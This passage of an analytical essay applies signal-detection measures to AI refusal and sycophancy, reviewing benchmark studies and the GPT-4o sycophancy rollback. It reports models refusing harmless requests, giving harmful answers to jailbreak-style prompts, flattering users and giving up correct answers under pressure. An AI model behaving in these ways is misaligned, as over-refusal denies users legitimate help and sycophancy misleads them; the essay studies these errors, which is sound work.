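where the type is toxic or harmless and P(type) is its share of the whole benchmark. If the benchmark is split evenly, both groups in the example come out at 50%. The adjustment reached 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model. It doesn't affect comparisons between models, which all received the same prompts.

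Al Hasan and Biswas describe refusal behaviour as stable within families. Their figures support this only loosely:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench) | Harmful prompts answered unsafely (OR-Bench) | Harmless prompts refused (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.38% | 0.00% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 17.08% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% | 8.61% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.85% | 4.30% | 3.24% |
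| Qwen-2-7B | 2.91% | 0.33% | 2.67% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 3.32% |

Llama refused more harmless prompts than Qwen in every generation. But on ToxiGen, a test built around hate speech, Llama's false refusals more than doubled and then halved across generations. With so few generations, the statistical tests for differences between the two families were inconclusive (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance).

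Two of the changes look like real improvements. Qwen-2.5 gave far fewer unsafe answers than Qwen-1.5, and the two had about the same rate of false refusals. Llama-3.1 refused a third as many harmless OR-Bench prompts as Llama-3, while its rate of unsafe answers rose by 0.16 points, well within a margin of error of about half a point.

The rates of unsafe answers depend heavily on the judge, though. The two judges' estimates had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. One of the researchers then reviewed 50 cases where the judges disagreed, and reportedly agreed with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41. The two counts can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in every case.

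### More harmful answers, with false refusals unmeasured

Many safety tests contain only harmful requests. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent 726 such prompts, half of them with images, to four models and later to their successors. Human raters scored the responses. The attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that produced any harmful content, rose from between 4% and 7% for GPT-4o to about 27% for GPT-5, and from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to nearly 20% for Sonnet 4.5. The paper summarises these as increases of 8% and 10%, but the rates it reports imply increases of about 21 and at least 16 percentage points. Mistral's and Alibaba's models changed less and mostly improved.

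Outright refusals fell substantially for both the GPT and Claude models. Ford and colleagues call the overall pattern alignment drift, but it could also be a deliberate reduction in needless refusals. The test lacked matching harmless prompts, and a rough calculation shows how much the interpretation depends on them. If GPT-4o refused 20% of harmless prompts that resemble the 726 harmful ones, and every response without harmful content counts as a refusal, its d′ would be 2.4, assuming equal variances. If GPT-5 refused only about 3% of the harmless prompts, it would have the same d′ and would just be less ready to refuse. If it still refused 20%, its d′ would have dropped to about 1.5.

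Different raters worked on the two phases, which could also have changed the rates. A model that partially answers instead of flatly refusing also gives raters more to object to. The comparison would be far more informative if each of the 726 prompts had a harmless counterpart and the same raters judged every model.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused biomedical questions more often than Opus 4.6 or 4.8, but was at least as accurate when it did answer. Its raw scores therefore understate its knowledge on some benchmarks. Because the exam questions are all harmless, they can't show whether the refusals came with any safety benefit. That depends on how many dangerous biological requests Fable 5 also refused.

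### One line for every way of training an agent

A controlled training experiment can show more than a comparison of releases. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used the ToolEmu benchmark to train AI agents, which act through software tools. Most of ToolEmu's 144 tasks are legitimate requests with a hidden risk. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Another model simulates the tools, and a third gives each attempt separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

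Plaut trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gives a model pairs of attempts and makes the preferred one more likely. Each model was trained on each of three preferences: for the safer attempt, the more helpful one, and the one with the higher average of the two scores. Plaut also trained each model for safety and then helpfulness, and in the reverse order. The models kept 84% of the safety gain after later helpfulness training, but almost none of the helpfulness gain after later safety training.

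In every configuration, a gain in safety came with a roughly proportional loss of helpfulness. The changes from the starting models fell close to a straight line (R² = 0.77), and training for both safety and helpfulness at once still gave a result on that line.

This tradeoff isn't inherent in the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which supplied some of the training attempts, scored well on both measures, and an agent that looks up what it needs before acting usually scores 3 on each. Safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated in the training data (R² = 0.01), so the tradeoff must have come from the training or from what these small models could learn.

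The rule for choosing pairs may be part of the cause. The combined training used only pairs of attempts whose average scores differed by at least 2. A total refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, which averages 1.5. A reckless completion scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, which averages 1.5 or 2. Even a perfect attempt averages at most 1.5 points more than either of these, so pairs comparing a careful attempt with a refusal or a reckless completion never entered the data. The combined training therefore could not directly teach a model that checking first is better than refusing or guessing. Plaut also notes that the combined data had far fewer pairs, and does not settle what caused the line.

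Some of the slope comes from how helpfulness is scored. Plaut removed every reference to safety from the instructions for grading helpfulness, to keep the two measures separate. In one run, an agent that guessed the metformin dose got 3 for helpfulness, while one that stopped to ask for it got 2, even though asking may well have been the right thing to do.

The result is therefore much better evidence of a limit in this training method than of a limit in the problem. A direct test would be to train only on pairs in which the preferred attempt is at least as good on both scores and clearly better on one. If models trained on enough of these pairs still stayed on the line, limited ability would become a more likely explanation.

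### Adding partial answers to the choice

OpenAI combined the two aims differently when it trained GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a model answer fully, give general information without operational detail, or decline and suggest something safer. During reinforcement learning, each response gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. The reward is 0 for both a dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 and a safe refusal with h = 0 and s = 1. Plaut's average would give each of them half the maximum. A safe partial answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6.

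This matters most when the wording of a request doesn't reveal its purpose. One of Yuan and colleagues' examples asks for technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. A fireworks technician and a bomber could send the same words, and no refusal threshold can separate them. Partial answers can't either, but they reduce the downside of treating both the same way.

The cleanest test compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe as the other version when it was clearly benign or malicious. Its safe responses were slightly more helpful on benign and unclear prompts, and more than one point more helpful on a four-point scale on malicious ones. On a separate set of 620 prompts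 about biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, judged 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They preferred the new version for helpfulness in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained one in 30%.

The products showed larger gains. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than OpenAI's earlier o3 by 9 points on unclear requests and 10 points on malicious ones. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses to the biological prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in much more than safety training, so the method may explain only part of the improvement.

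The controlled result is good evidence that refusal training had left the older version short of the training frontier. The helpfulness gain on malicious requests is less impressive than it looks, because the grading scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2. Yuan and colleagues also average helpfulness only over safe responses, so the two versions' averages come from different sets of responses. OpenAI was testing its own method. The labelling problems in the system-prompt study showed that other evaluators also need to score such answers carefully.

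### Sycophancy as two errors

For sycophancy, a hit is accepting a valid correction and a false alarm is accepting an invalid one. A model that never changes its answer makes no false alarms, so it would get a perfect score on a test with only invalid corrections. *GeoContext* (2026) gives this reason for not using raw accuracy to score how models respond to claims about where a photograph was taken.

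Whether pushback from users helps overall also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If a share a of its first answers are right, H is its hit rate and F its false-alarm rate, challenging every answer raises accuracy when

(1 − a) × H > a × F.

With H at 40% and F at 20%, a model that starts with 50 right answers in 100 gains 20 more and loses 10, while one that starts with 80 gains 8 and loses 16. More accurate models therefore have to be more selective about when they give way.

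Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both rates on four sets of questions. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one without giving any evidence. If it was wrong, the model received a reference note that supported the right one. The average results were:

| Model | Right answers given up under bare pressure | Wrong answers corrected after evidence |
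|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% |

Qwen3 yields to challenges less often than Llama-3.1, and it is also better at yielding when its answer is wrong. If Llama-3.1 had ignored about three quarters of all challenges at random, it would have matched Qwen3's false-alarm rate but corrected only about 15% of its wrong answers.

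Ma and colleagues then used DPO to train each model to resist pressure. With Llama-3.1 on the fact-checking set EX-FEVER, this reduced yielding by 32.9 points but also reduced corrections by 53.7. On PopQA questions, the same kind of training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and raised corrections by 9.6. Training on both aims together reduced yielding and raised corrections in 10 of the 16 pairings of model and question set, for at least one way of presenting the evidence.

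Ma and colleagues emphasise the tradeoffs that remained after joint training, but the 10 successes are just as informative because they show that better pairs of error rates were achievable. Qwen3 had the best starting point and improved on both error rates in only one of its four pairings. This is what one would expect of a model closer to the frontier, but the training may instead have suited it badly, since training it only to resist pressure also failed to reduce its yielding on any of the four sets.

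### Do later models discriminate better?

The evidence is mixed, partly because many comparisons count only one of the two types of error. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The scores don't improve steadily across generations, and they don't measure how readily each generation accepted valid corrections.

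Some low sycophancy scores come from stubbornness. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) scores sycophancy and stubbornness separately for GPT-5. In one scenario, GPT-5's sycophancy score was 0 at minimal reasoning effort and between 0.06 and 0.10 at higher settings, so a test of sycophancy alone would have ranked minimal effort best. But its stubbornness score at minimal effort was 0.76.

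Claude Opus 5 may be a similar case. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were right and half were wrong, and the published rates pool them. Opus 5's 21% could therefore mean that it adopted 42% of users' right suggestions and none of the wrong ones, or 21% of each. With trustworthy sources, Opus 5 can't have adopted more than 54% of the right suggestions, and Sonnet 5 must have adopted at least 96% of the wrong ones.

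Shapira and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge a change of answer by the support the model had at the time, whether or not the new answer is right. By that standard, Sonnet 5 distinguishes better between sources and users, with a gap of 20 points between its responses to them, compared with 6 for Opus 5. The standard is reasonable when a model has no other information. But a model that knows the answer has good reason to resist even a reliable source, so it still matters whether the suggestion is right or wrong.

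Instructions against sycophancy, like Ma and colleagues' training, also made models less willing to follow trustworthy sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. When Shapira and colleagues disabled a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became less likely to accept reliable corrections. Sycophancy and deference to reliable information seem to share some mechanisms, which would explain why crude interventions reduce both.

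Reasoning appears to help separate caving in from self-correction. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the two rise and fall together when a model cannot finish its reasoning. With full replies they no longer do, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) similarly found that written reasoning protected right answers more than wrong ones. An evaluator who cuts replies short to save money could therefore mistake the effect of a poor configuration for a tradeoff.

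*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 500 school mathematics problems with valid and misleading hints. Under four ordinary prompting methods, the model accepted every valid hint and followed 8% to 11% of the misleading ones. Under a stricter method that checks the reasoning, it followed none of the misleading hints but accepted only 88% of the valid ones. If both kinds of hint are equally common, the stricter method is worth using when following a misleading hint is more than about 1.5 times as bad as rejecting a valid one. That is probably true here, because the method solves the problem again after rejecting a hint, so rejecting a valid one mainly adds computation.

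Some recent models can therefore distinguish valid corrections from invalid ones quite well, at least on problems they can check on their own. A lower sycophancy score alone doesn't show that a newer release has this ability.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI first changed the system prompt to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In May, the company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

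OpenAI's usual tests and a trial with users had looked good before release. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test that tracked sycophancy, and it went ahead with the launch.

The relative weight of the rewards is a setting, and OpenAI had changed it. But the result can only loosely be called a chosen operating point, because nobody had measured what would be lost in exchange for the extra user approval. The rollback shows that OpenAI already had a less sycophantic model, but not whether the update had moved GPT-4o along a tradeoff curve or onto a worse one. Telling these apart would require comparing its responses to valid and invalid corrections before and after the update, and perhaps measuring flattery separately, since a model can praise a bad idea without abandoning any correct answer.

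### When "a chosen point" becomes an excuse

A developer could describe almost any failure as a choice. If a model refuses too much, the company was being careful, and if it flatters people, the company wanted it to be warm. Used this way, the idea of an operating point can't be wrong and so explains nothing. The claim is only worth accepting if the developer can provide three things:

1. A demonstrated setting. Someone has to run the same model with a changed threshold, instruction or other setting and show that the error falls.
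2. A measured price. The developer has to report how much the opposite error rose, on cases that resemble the first set.
3. A result on unseen items. Both rates have to come from cases that played no part in finding the setting.

Suppose a company says its chatbot refuses 20% of harmless medical questions because the company chose to make it cautious. The company could test this explanation by predicting in advance, for example, that a certain instruction will cut these refusals to 5% and raise harmful answers from 2% to 4%. If the rates on new questions are 18% and 4%, the explanation has failed, at least for that instruction.

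Some of the work described earlier meets these conditions. Dong and colleagues used distillation to shift the criterion of their FlipAct models and reported both accuracy and sensitivity on held-out questions. But the models trained to abstain with TruthRL kept nearly the same coverage when the reward for abstaining changed, so the choice of reward doesn't explain their coverage. The multimodal study doesn't show what would get worse if GPT-5 gave fewer harmful answers. To meet the conditions for Claude Opus 5's blocked prompts, Anthropic would have to publish both error rates at another classifier threshold.

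The conditions put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a better setting exists, because critics can never prove that one doesn't. However many prompts they try, an untested one might work. Meeting all three conditions shows that the developer could have chosen differently and what it would have given up by doing so, but not that its choice was good. This gives users and regulators something definite to object to.
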